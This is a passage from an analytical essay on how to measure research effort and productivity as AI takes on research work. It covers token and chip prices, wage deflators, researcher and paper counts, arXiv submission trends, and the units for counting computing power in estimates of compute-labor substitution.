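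Tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models, became cheaper over the same year. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) describes token prices and chip rents moving in opposite directions. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from the payments company Ramp showing that the price businesses actually paid per token fell 41% between March and September. Kress put the fall since May at nearly 60%.

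Tokens can get cheaper while chip rents rise if each chip produces more tokens. Suppose rents rise 38% and token prices fall 41% over the same months. A seller must then get 2.3 times as many tokens from each hour of chip time (1.38 ÷ 0.59) or accept a lower profit. Profits may have shrunk too. The Chinese company DeepSeek cut the price of one model by 75% in May, and Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) cites an industry insider who said DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity. Kress argued that cheap tokens were pushing up rents because customers responded by using far more of them.

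The right price therefore depends on what the laboratory buys. In 2026, AI became cheaper for a university that pays for tokens, while an AI company that runs its own models on rented chips faced higher rents, even if it did the same work with the same model. If the company's engineers get more tokens out of each chip, that gain is arguably a result of its research, and an index based on rents doesn't count it as effort.

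The steepest price declines appear when quality is held constant. Korinek and McKelvey tracked the cheapest model at each level of performance on standard tests and found that its price per token fell by about 97% a year. Answers also became roughly 2.2 times longer each year, so the price per answer fell by less, about 94%. Each year, a dollar bought 16 times as much AI output of a given quality as the year before. They note that statistical agencies treat quality-adjusted falls of 20% to 30% a year as outliers.

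The next table applies the error formula to four of these prices, assuming that computing takes 70% of the budget, wages rise by 4 log points a year, and the whole computing bill follows the price in question.

| Price | Period | Change | Error over the period, in log points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year rental of an H100 (SemiAnalysis) | October 2025 to March 2026 | +38% | −21 |
| Computing power, US average (Korinek and McKelvey) | One year, 2023–2025 average | −22% | +20 |
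| Tokens, as businesses bought them (Roytburg) | March to September 2026 | −41% | +38 |
| AI output of fixed quality (Korinek and McKelvey) | One year, trend | −94% | +200 |

The last row needs the most caution. A quality-adjusted price tracks a product of constant quality, which buyers may not want. The blog Conversable Economist gives the example of American computers, whose official price index fell by three quarters between 2005 and 2018, although hardly anyone in 2018 wanted a computer from 2005. It also notes that extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users beyond some point. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain. If a laboratory's work now depends on harder questions, it gains little from a 94% fall in the price of answers that last year's model could give.

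There is also no standard basket of tokens, and Phillips (2026) warns in *The AI boom has a new complication* that no single price captures all the activity. Stan (2026) reports in *AI token prices fell 98% but enterprise bills tripled* that companies were spending far more on AI despite the falling price. Taken literally, the figures in that title mean companies bought 150 times as many tokens, while a wage deflator would show their AI use roughly tripling. But if companies also moved to newer, more expensive models, the price they paid fell by less than 98% and the quantity rose by less than 150-fold.

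### What if AI changes the wage?

So far the wage has risen steadily while other prices changed. In a laboratory that uses AI heavily, researchers' pay can also change a great deal, and there is little published evidence on it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which studies four AI companies, could take average pay from financial statements only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the rest it relied on job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. It also used salaries instead of total pay, assuming that salary always made up 40% of the total. If share grants grew until salary was only 25% of the total, total pay would rise by 60% with no change in the salary series.

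A few very large pay packages can distort the average wage even when the data are perfect. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers at $500,000 each and spends $1 billion on computing. It then raises the pay of ten of them to $100 million each to stop a competitor from hiring them. Everyone does the same work as before, with the same amount of computing.

The company's research budget rises from $1.5 billion to about $2.5 billion, and its average pay triples to about $1.5 million. Dividing the budget by average pay makes effort appear to fall from 3,000 researchers to about 1,670. Dividing by an ordinary graduate wage of $100,000 makes it appear to rise from 15,000 to about 25,000. A price index that followed the same people in the same jobs would show no change, which is correct here. Median pay would not solve the problem, because it stays at $500,000 and makes effort appear to rise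 by two thirds.

Automation can also raise average pay even if nobody's salary changes. Suppose a laboratory employs 50 junior researchers at $100,000 each and 50 senior ones at $300,000. It replaces the juniors with AI that does the same work for the same $5 million. The budget is still $20 million, but average pay has risen from $200,000 to $300,000, so the effective number of researchers falls from 100 to 67.

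Pay may fall where people and AI compete for the same work. If AI can do a $200,000 job for $50,000, and any laboratory can buy as much AI as it likes, few laboratories will keep paying $200,000 for that job. Suppose pay drops to $50,000. A laboratory that spends its whole budget on such work can now buy four times as much of it, and dividing its budget by the new wage correctly shows effort quadrupling.

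But if 70% of the budget goes to experiments whose price has not changed, dividing by the lower wage quadruples the measured quantity of experiments as well. The wage has fallen by 139 log points, so by the formula above the deflator overstates the growth of effort by 97 log points.

The price of AI could also rise toward the wage. Korinek and McKelvey suggest that once AI can do most kinds of work, buyers will compare its price with human pay instead of with the price of last year's model, and that AI's price may then fall more slowly or even rise. Either way, the gap between wage growth and AI price growth would shrink or reverse, so an error calculated from 2023 to 2025 trends would be misleading.

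### Inputs that start near zero

The share-weighted index also has a weakness. It multiplies each input's growth by its cost share, but a new input starts with almost no share and then grows extremely fast. At OpenAI, for example, AI coding's share of the company's research computing grew 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues still assume that total research effort triples each year, as staff and chips have done, because they think AI workers take only a small part of the budget.

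To see how much the choice of share matters, suppose AI agents account for 0.1% of a laboratory's $100 million research budget in January. By July the laboratory uses 100 times as many agents, while all prices and its other purchases stay the same. Its budget is now $109.9 million. Since no price has changed, effort has also grown by 9.9%, or 9.4 log points.

A 100-fold increase in the input is 461 log points. Weighting it by the January share gives growth in effort of only 0.5 log points. The July share, 9.1%, gives 42 log points, and the average of the two shares gives 21. Updating the shares every month gives 9.8, which is close to the correct figure. An annual survey of research spending would be too infrequent for an input that grows this quickly.

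Frequent updating doesn't help when an input first appears, because growth from zero is infinite and there is no earlier price to compare with. Statisticians call this the new-goods problem, and their usual solution is to leave a product out until it has two prices. Korinek and McKelvey cite a 1999 study by Jerry Hausman, which found that leaving out mobile phones made the American price index for telecommunications rise about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast. Their own index of AI prices adds each new level of performance a month after it appears. It records how quickly that level becomes cheaper but leaves out the benefit of being able to buy it at all, which may be the larger gain for a researcher.

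Economists can estimate the missing gain by asking at what price nobody would have bought the product, and treating its arrival as a fall from that price. A formula by the economist Robert Feenstra does this for inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. If a new input takes a share s of spending, the price index should be multiplied by:

(1 − s)^(1/(σ − 1))

Suppose AI agents go from nothing to 10% of a research budget. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 3, agents are a fairly close substitute for what the laboratory already had, and the price index should be 5% lower and effort about 5% higher. If σ is 1.5, the index should be 19% lower and effort 23% higher, because the laboratory could not easily replace what the agents do. The adjustment therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured well. The formula breaks down when σ is one or less, because the laboratory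 could then have done no research without the agents.

### What the wage still measures

The wage deflator is still useful for measuring how much labor society gives up to do research. For the company whose spending tripled, that amount grew by 106 log points, while the index grew by 130.

The extra 24 points come mainly from cheaper computing, which is largely the result of research at chipmakers. A wage deflator treats that improvement as higher productivity at the AI company, which is misleading if the question is whether the company's researchers are finding new algorithms more easily. The wage deflator makes more sense for a whole country, because national research spending already includes the chipmakers' laboratories. Counting both their spending and the additional computing as effort would count the same work twice.

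Extraordinary pay distorts this measure of cost even when the deflator is a general wage. When a company pays ten researchers $100 million each, most of the money is a transfer from investors to staff and uses up no additional labor. Dividing total spending by a general wage counts that transfer as research effort, so an analyst would have to subtract it from the budget first.

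## What do counts of researchers and their papers show once AI shares the work?

A headcount contains no prices, so it needs no deflator. When two companies bid up the pay of the same ten specialists, their combined headcount stays at ten. Author lists also let analysts count researchers in decades that lack usable financial records. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), for example, traced about 5.4 million natural scientists through papers published between 1980 and 2025.

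People may also be the input that limits research. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of AI agents a topic or a whole field, access to its literature and an instruction to keep making progress. Within weeks the agents had written notes, draft papers and formal proofs that the two researchers expected to need months to review, so more agents would only have added to the backlog. Where too few people can check AI's results, the number who can may be a better guide to how fast knowledge can grow than the number of agents.

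But a headcount leaves out AI's share of the work, so dividing output by it no longer shows how productive the research process is.

### Output per researcher and overall productivity

Output per researcher is the research equivalent of labor productivity, and overall productivity is the equivalent of total factor productivity. With cost shares as weights:

growth of overall productivity = growth of output − (labor's share × growth of headcount) − (non-labor share × growth of other inputs)

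The two shares add up to one, so subtracting the growth of headcount from the growth of output and rearranging gives:

growth of output per researcher = growth of overall productivity + (non-labor share × growth of other inputs per researcher)

Suppose a laboratory keeps the same 20 researchers, spends 40% of its budget on AI and equipment, and increases those inputs by 50 log points in a year. Its output, and therefore its output per researcher, rises by 20 log points, or 22%. But the extra inputs account for 0.4 × 50 = 20 log points, which is the whole increase, so overall productivity has not changed.

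Output per researcher can rise while overall productivity, the output from each unit of combined inputs, falls. Suppose an AI company spends 70% of its research budget on computing. In one year its staff grows by 80 log points, its computing by 140 and its output by 110. Output per researcher rises by 30 log points, or 35%. But computing per researcher grows by 60 log points, which should have raised output per researcher by 0.7 × 60 = 42 log points. The actual rise is 12 less than that, so overall productivity has fallen by 12 log points.

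Equipment per researcher grows slowly in a conventional laboratory, so the gap and the wage deflator's error are equally small there, and economists could usually ignore the gap.

The gap has no upper limit, because AI can shrink the human input toward zero. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, had an AI model collect data, run the statistics and draft a paper under his direction. The work took about 3.75 hours, and he estimates that a comparable analysis would normally take at least a working week. Even if all 3.75 hours count as his own labor, his output per hour rose roughly elevenfold compared with a 40-hour week. That measure counts only human hours, so it leaves out the model's work, which included 176 calls to software tools.

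A university can still use output per researcher to estimate how many results to expect from each position, as long as it gives every new researcher the same AI. But the figure is misleading as evidence that ideas have become easier to find.

### Do scientists who use AI publish more?

Most of the evidence on AI and research output counts papers per scientist. The largest figure comes from Hao and colleagues, who found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not. They trained a language model to recognize papers that used AI methods and applied it to 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. AI papers also clustered more closely by subject, with samples of them spanning 4.63% less of a numerical map of topics than samples of other papers.

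The factor of three doesn't measure how much more productive a scientist would become by using AI, because the study counts anyone who has published an AI paper as an AI user, and prolific scientists have more chances to publish one. The classifier labeled 0.75% of all papers as AI papers. If it had chosen them at random, a scientist with three papers would have had a 2.2% chance of counting as an AI user, and a scientist with 30 papers a 20% chance. AI users would then look more productive even if AI had no effect on productivity.

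Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation. Their data also mostly predate modern language models, so the AI they studied is largely conventional machine learning, such as programs that classify images.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied writing with language models more directly. They searched the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints, papers that authors post online before peer review, and flagged those with word patterns typical of these models. They dated each author's adoption to the first flagged paper, then compared the change in that author's output with the change for similar authors who were never flagged. Adoption was associated with 36.2% more papers on arXiv, the main preprint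 server for physics, mathematics and computer science, 52.9% more on its counterpart for biology, and 59.8% more on one for the social sciences.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) demonstrated in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that the method of dating adoption can create such a rise by itself. Suppose an author writes 0.5 papers a month on average, and a detector flags one paper in five at random. The month before the first flag cannot contain a flagged paper, and months without flagged papers tend to have fewer papers. Under standard assumptions, the author's expected output in that month is 0.4 papers. After the first flag it returns to 0.5, so a comparison with the month before shows a 25% increase even though the author's underlying rate hasn't changed.

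Renault and colleagues then reran the analysis on arXiv papers, using flags that had nothing to do with AI. Output rose by 36 log points after adoption with the real type of AI detector, by 37 when they flagged abstracts containing "data", "paper" or "find", and by 30 on average with random flags.

In a reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the problem is real but argue that it explains only part of the result. The size of the false increase depends on how many papers are flagged, so they flagged papers at random at the same rate as their detector. The rise was still larger with the detector than with random flags, by 12 log points under a loose definition of AI use and 18 under a strict one. The difference was 7 log points in a more cautious comparison, where the control group included authors who adopted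 AI later. They do not claim that AI caused any of these differences. The controlled comparisons leave an association of roughly 7% to 20%, well below the original 36%.

An effect of this size would be hard to see in the total number of papers. If a fifth of authors use AI and each writes 10% more papers, the total rises by 2%, while arXiv's monthly submissions normally vary by about 5% around their trend. This may be why *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) found few breaks after 2022 in the long-running trends of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025.

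### A flood of papers in 2026

Soon after those data end, in September 2026, authors submitted a record 40,363 papers to arXiv, roughly double the monthly number two years earlier. From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, citing a rise in thin, fragmented and machine-written work.

Contaldi separated this surge from the growth of AI as a research subject by excluding every paper listed under computer science. The number of remaining papers grew by 8.1% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, close to the archive's usual rate, and then ran 17% above that trend until September 2026. The rise above trend began soon after companies released AI agents that could work for long periods on their own. Mathematics was 27% above its trend and astrophysics 9%, while quantitative biology was 12% below. The rise was generally largest in fields where a researcher can do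 all the work at a desk. Contaldi's evidence is the timing of the rise and the differences between fields, so it cannot show which papers used AI.

In mathematics, submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later, a factor of 2.08. The number of distinct authors rose from 8,267 to 13,536, and Contaldi attributes 67% of the growth in papers, measured in logarithms, to this increase. Much of the increase in authors probably reflects existing mathematicians publishing more often, since the number of mathematicians in the world can hardly have grown by 64% in a year. A monthly author count includes only those who submitted a paper that month, so a mathematician who used to finish a paper every six months and now finishes one every three will appear twice as often.

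Author counts that cover a whole year suffer less from this problem but have another. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, studied computer science papers using the identity:

number of papers = number of authors × papers per author

The counts here divide each paper equally among its coauthors, so every paper counts once. On arXiv, growth in the number of authors accounts for 98.9% of the growth in papers between 2022 and 2025, and papers per author barely changed. Yet authors who published there in both 2021 and 2025 increased their output by 41%, from 0.70 papers a year to 0.99. The average across all authors stayed near 0.5 because about two-thirds of authors in 2025 had first published there after 2021, and these newcomers averaged only 0.33 papers.

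Neither figure isolates the effect of AI. Authors who are still publishing after four years are an unusually committed group, and many will have become more senior. Li and colleagues found that about three-quarters of newcomers to arXiv's computer science section between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, so part of the growth in "researchers" is existing researchers changing where they post their work.

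Output per researcher can rise or fall depending on how credit is divided among coauthors. The average computer science author's name appeared on 1.54 papers a year in 2010–2012 and 2.36 in 2023–2025, a 53% rise if every coauthor gets full credit. But the average number of authors per paper grew from 2.64 to 4.75, so papers per author fell by 15% if coauthors share the credit. The 15% fall is the relevant figure for research productivity, because full credit counts the same paper once for each coauthor.

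AI may be starting to reverse the growth of teams. Between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, the number of single-author papers rose by 70% in mathematics and 71% in condensed matter physics. In quantitative biology it rose by 44%, even though the field's total output fell. Contaldi found no such shift in experimental particle physics, where large collaborations run the measurements. If AI is doing what a coauthor used to do, papers per author will rise, as the decomposition above implies, because the count of inputs no longer includes that work.

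### When a paper contains less new knowledge

Papers per researcher can also rise because each paper contributes less. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) review at least five measures of research productivity in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* and find that they do not move together. Publications per researcher have risen sharply with AI, but measures of novelty and of how far new work displaces old work show no similar gain.

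Some signs that once helped readers judge a paper have also become unreliable. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely to if they were AI-assisted. Publication is a rough test of quality, particularly for recent preprints that may still be under review, but scores from 28,000 referee reports at a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

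Adding this change to the decomposition gives:

growth of papers per researcher = growth of papers per unit of new knowledge + growth of overall productivity + (non-labor share × growth of other inputs per researcher)

If the number of mathematicians stayed about the same, papers per mathematician rose by 73 log points between September 2025 and September 2026. Some of that rise may come from thinner papers, some from additional AI, and some from a real improvement in how mathematicians work. Only the last is productivity in the sense that growth economists mean, and it can't be separated from the other two using submission counts alone, even with a better headcount.

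The new limit on submissions creates another break in the data, because it restricts how many papers a person can submit but not how many they can write. Its early effect seems to have been small. By 23 October, the month's submissions were already 14% above the total for October 2025. In September, only 23.5% of mathematics papers had an author with three or more papers that month, so the limit could not have affected the rest.

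### The assistants behind the authors

Author lists also leave out some human work. Economists usually thank research assistants, who clean data and write code, in a paper's acknowledgements. An economist who works with two assistants and no coauthor therefore counts as one researcher.

Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, used the acknowledgements in working papers to see whether AI was replacing research assistants. From a collection of 56,585 papers in 24 series, he compared recent papers that included a statement of AI use with recent papers by the same economist that did not. Papers with a statement credited 0.548 more named assistants, which is about two-thirds of the 0.83 average for papers without one. They were also about five pages longer, mostly because their appendices were longer.

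Fourie's explanation is that AI lets researchers attempt larger projects. The hours of assistance on a paper equal the hours per piece of analysis times the number of pieces. If AI halves the time an assistant spends on each dataset, a team that still uses two datasets will need half as much assistance, but a team that moves from two to five will need 25% more.

If this explanation is right, the extra assistants should appear where AI helped with the analysis, and they did. Papers that reported using AI for coding, data or similar work credited 0.679 more assistants, while papers that reported using it only for writing credited no more than usual. Both groups had chosen to mention AI, so it is less likely that the extra assistants appear only because some economists write fuller acknowledgements.

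Fourie's evidence counts against a rapid disappearance of assistants, but it does not establish that economists are hiring more of them. Across the series run by institutions, the share of papers crediting any assistant stayed between 27% and 32% from 2022 to 2026, while the share disclosing AI use rose from zero to about a sixth. The evidence doesn't rule out that an ambitious project leads an economist to use more AI and more assistants at the same time. Disclosing AI use is voluntary, and the useful variation comes from the equivalent of only about three of the 24 series. Leaving out papers with more than eight assistants reduces the estimate by about two-fifths. Acknowledgements also don't record hours, so the same assistant may be dividing a fixed working week among more papers.

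The pattern is different in the natural sciences, where Hao and colleagues found an average of 1.99 junior authors on AI papers, compared with 2.89 on other papers. Both findings could be correct, because Hao and colleagues compare papers by different scientists and count only authors, while Fourie compares projects by the same economist. To learn whether AI is saving human effort, an analyst would need the hours of everyone involved, including people not listed as authors.

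### Why automation can increase staff numbers

AI companies have the strongest reasons to automate research, yet headcounts at the leading ones rose two- to three-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. This growth does not show that AI was doing little of the work.

Suppose a company's research project takes ten hours of human work, and AI takes over six of them at little cost. Each researcher can now complete 2.5 times as many projects, so hiring another is worth more to the company. If the company triples its number of projects, it needs 12 hours of human work for every 10 it needed before. It needs fewer researchers only if the number of projects grows less than 2.5-fold, perhaps because the company runs out of good ideas or chips for experiments.

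Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose headcount as one indicator of automation because a few researchers with AI might eventually do the work of many. But they expect human labor to become more valuable before full automation, and warn that headcounts could stay high or rise as long as some tasks, such as setting the direction of research, depend on people. Funding, the job market and changes of strategy also affect hiring, so even a fall in headcount would not be clear evidence of automation.

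AI creates work for people too. Castellacci and colleagues describe a model in which AI reduces the time spent on routine tasks but adds checking and compliance, so researchers may work more. In a survey that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. A headcount misses any change in hours per person, which a count of hours would capture.

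Total headcount is a poor measure of research staff at a fast-growing company, because many new hires may work in sales or customer support. Chan and colleagues would exclude those employees, along with engineers who build products on top of finished models, and count each research team separately. They also suggest tracking how much performance varies among researchers, since AI might help some people much more than others.

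Even a rapidly growing headcount can be a good measure of effort if other inputs grow with it, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. If other inputs per researcher stay constant, the last term of the decomposition is zero, and output per researcher grows at the same rate as overall productivity. Output per researcher will grow faster than overall productivity once AI agents and computing grow faster than staff. In the ten-hour project, that could happen while the company is still hiring. If AI later takes over the remaining four hours, the company may stop needing researchers for such projects, and its earlier headcounts would not have indicated this.

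## In what unit should computing power be counted?

AI agents and experiments both run on chips, so counting computing power captures research inputs that a headcount leaves out. Analysts can count it in dollars, in operations or in experiments of a given size. An AI company's research computing can be growing when measured in one of these units but not in another.

### Dollars, operations and experiments

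An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that training GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with the formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

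Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. Companies tune their final training runs to keep chips busy, but during experiments chips often sit idle between jobs or while someone fixes a bug. If a chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^24 operations at 30% utilization take about 940,000 chip-hours and cost $1.9 million. At 10% utilization, they cost $5.6 million. A laboratory that moves chips from final runs to experiments may therefore perform fewer operations for the same money.

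Operations also differ in precision. In Denain and Wu's figures, the same chip is about 50% faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, so a company can raise its count of operations just by using less precise arithmetic.

The remaining unit is the frontier experiment, which uses as much computing power as training the best current model. The case for this unit is that some ideas work on small models but fail on large ones, so researchers have to test them near full size. The number of these experiments a laboratory can run is its computing power for research divided by the computing power needed to train the best model.

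Suppose a laboratory's chips can perform 10^26 operations a year for research. If the best model takes 10^25 operations to train, the laboratory can run ten frontier experiments a year. If the next model takes four times as many operations, the same chips can run only two and a half frontier experiments a year.

Buying more chips helps only if the stock of chips grows faster than the models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year and that the computing power used to train a leading model has grown four- to five-fold a year. The next table shows one year at a laboratory that follows both trends. It assumes that models grow 4.5-fold and that the price of computing falls by 22%, the annual rate from 2023 to 2025.

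| Unit | Change in research computing over a year |
|---|---|
| Dollars | 2.6 times as much |
| Operations | 3.3 times as much |
| Frontier experiments | 27% fewer |

If the laboratory's staff also triples and computing has a weight of 70% in its research effort, effort grows 3.2-fold when computing is counted in operations but only 1.1-fold when it is counted in frontier experiments. If algorithmic efficiency triples in the same year, the return to research is 0.94 when counting operations and almost 10 when counting frontier experiments.

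### Do experiments have to be large?

Researchers usually test an idea on smaller models and extrapolate to full size. If they can learn as much from a run one-thousandth the size, the laboratory gets 1,000 times as many useful experiments from its chips. A constant factor like this raises the number of experiments without changing how fast that number grows. The growth rate changes only if researchers get better at extrapolating. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists better extrapolation as one way around a shortage of computing power, along with experiments that need less of it and algorithmic advances that need no experiments.

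There is some evidence that the size of training runs matters. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most computing power to find and validate. The transformer, the design behind most language models, gives large gains in large training runs but relatively small gains in small runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency in the first stage of training has improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale.

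Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for that gap. Companies expected to have more and more chips, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of small runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for such algorithms, as university laboratories already do to some extent. If this explanation is right, the need for large experiments partly reflects past growth in computing power and could weaken if that growth slowed.

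Newer models don't always take more computing power to train. Epoch AI found that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, although the company had usually used about 100 times more for each whole-numbered generation. An analyst who takes the newest model as the standard would therefore record a jump in the number of frontier experiments OpenAI could run, even if it had bought no new chips. The count wouldn't jump if the analyst kept the largest model as the standard.

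### Can researchers replace computing power?

Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale used both units when they tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (August 2025). If the elasticity were below one, a shortage of chips would increasingly hold research back, no matter how many AI researchers a company could run.

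Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When computing becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily use one in place of the other will buy much more computing per employee. For a company that minimizes its costs and has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, the relation is:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

K is research computing, measured in operations, H is the number of staff, w is average pay and r is the price of an operation. If pay doubles relative to the price of an operation, computing per employee rises fourfold when σ is 2 and doesn't change when σ is zero.

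To count in frontier experiments, Whitfill and Wu divide K by T, the computing power that the company uses to train its models. The price of an experiment is then r × T. Substituting these into the first equation and rearranging gives:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

The two regressions therefore explain the same quantity, computing per employee, and both allow for permanent differences between companies. The only difference is that the regression for frontier experiments also controls for training compute.

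The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The regressions use 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years listed for the four companies add up to 25. When computing is counted in operations, the estimated elasticity of substitution between computing and labor, σ, is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. When computing is counted in frontier experiments, the estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make experiments and labor perfect complements, so adding researchers without adding frontier experiments would achieve nothing.

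### Why the unit changes the answer

A simplified company shows how the same purchases can lead to opposite conclusions.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 | 200 |
| Pay per person | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Research computing, in units | 10 | 1,000 |
| Price of a unit | $1 million | $0.1 million |
| Units needed to train the best model | 30 | 3,000 |

Computing's share of the research budget rises from 33% to 71%. An analyst who counts operations sees that computing became ten times cheaper relative to staff and that the company bought 50 times as much of it per employee. The implied elasticity is ln 50 ÷ ln 10, or 1.7, which is a strong response to the price.

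If an analyst counts computing power in frontier experiments, the price of a unit rises from $30 million to $300 million. The company can afford a third of an experiment in each year, but its workforce doubles, so experiments per employee fall by half while their relative price rises tenfold. That is a small cut for such a large price increase, which makes experiments look hard to do without. The implied elasticity is ln 2 ÷ ln 10, or 0.3.

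In both calculations, computing takes a growing share of the budget. That is a sign of substitution if computing is getting cheaper and of complementarity if it is getting more expensive. The choice of unit determines which conclusion the analyst reaches.

### How much can the data show?

Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research computing, so they estimated it by dividing each company's training compute, taken from Epoch AI's database of models, by three. They chose three because one news report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and training computing at a ratio of one to three. They applied this ratio to every company in every year, and they warn that the estimate based on frontier experiments "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed.

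The consequences are larger than that warning suggests. If research computing is always a third of training compute, every company runs the same number of frontier experiments every year, whether it has 100 employees or 2,000. Training compute is then part of the regression's outcome and also its control variable, so it cancels out and leaves only headcount. The estimate of −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, companies had 0.1% more staff when pay was 1% higher relative to the price of computing, but it contains no information about how many experiments they ran.

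The same problem affects the choice between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu point out that if operations were the right unit, controlling for training compute should not change the estimate, yet doing so lowered it from 2.58 to about zero. But the research series is derived from the training series, so any error in the training series appears in both, and these shared errors could lower the estimate substantially even if operations were the right unit.

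Other inputs are also rough. The headcounts include operations and product staff. In years when a company released no major model, its training compute stays at the previous year's figure. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company used. When they allow for uncertainty in the data, the standard errors are 0.66 for operations and 0.42 for frontier experiments, which gives 95% ranges of roughly 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7. Frontier experiments and labor could therefore be only moderate complements.

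They also varied the sample and the method:

| Version | σ, operations | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe all the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below one and 2.58 is above it, and the estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to distinguish from one. The elasticity is the change in computing per employee divided by the change in relative prices, so a price series that falls faster gives a lower elasticity for the same purchases. The finding that computing and labor are substitutes therefore depends on the measure of computing's price as well as on the unit.

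The regression cannot show which unit is right. Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment that would give better evidence, in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and compares what they achieve. They say this would be expensive and suggest the cheaper alternative of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

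### Where AI companies use their research compute

An analyst also has to decide which computing to include, whatever the unit. Experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI workers are both used to find new algorithms. A final training run mainly applies what researchers have already found, so it is closer to production than to research, although company accounts usually count all three as research and development.

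Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024. News reports said the company spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on serving users and $1 billion on research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes research spending $2 billion and the total for research and development $5 billion. It combined training and research because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them. Whitfill and Wu's ratio of one to three matches the reported figures for research and training, so it depends on a distinction that outsiders can't interpret.

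Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models that OpenAI released or announced between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour each, which gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion. For other models, it estimated the cost from the number of operations. Its estimate for all the final runs together was about $500 million. The remaining 90% or so of the spending, which Cunningham and colleagues count as experimental compute, also covers synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. The spending figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024 and include a projection for the last three months of the year.

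Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their computing costs when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared these costs with estimates for the companies' published models and again found that final runs accounted for a minority of the spending. They expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because such companies can copy what works. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits this expectation, but Z.ai's share does not. Without one family of models, Hailuo, MiniMax's share would fall from 22.6% to about 12%.

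Open projects provide measurements instead of estimates. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the chip time used to develop Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) does the same for the research behind Moshi, a speech model.

| Developer or model | Share of final runs | Measured in |
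|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% of $5 billion | Dollars |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% of $141 million | Dollars |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% of $216 million | Dollars |
| Olmo 3 | 17.8% of 8.3 million chip-hours | Chip time |
| Moshi | Under 4% | Computing power |

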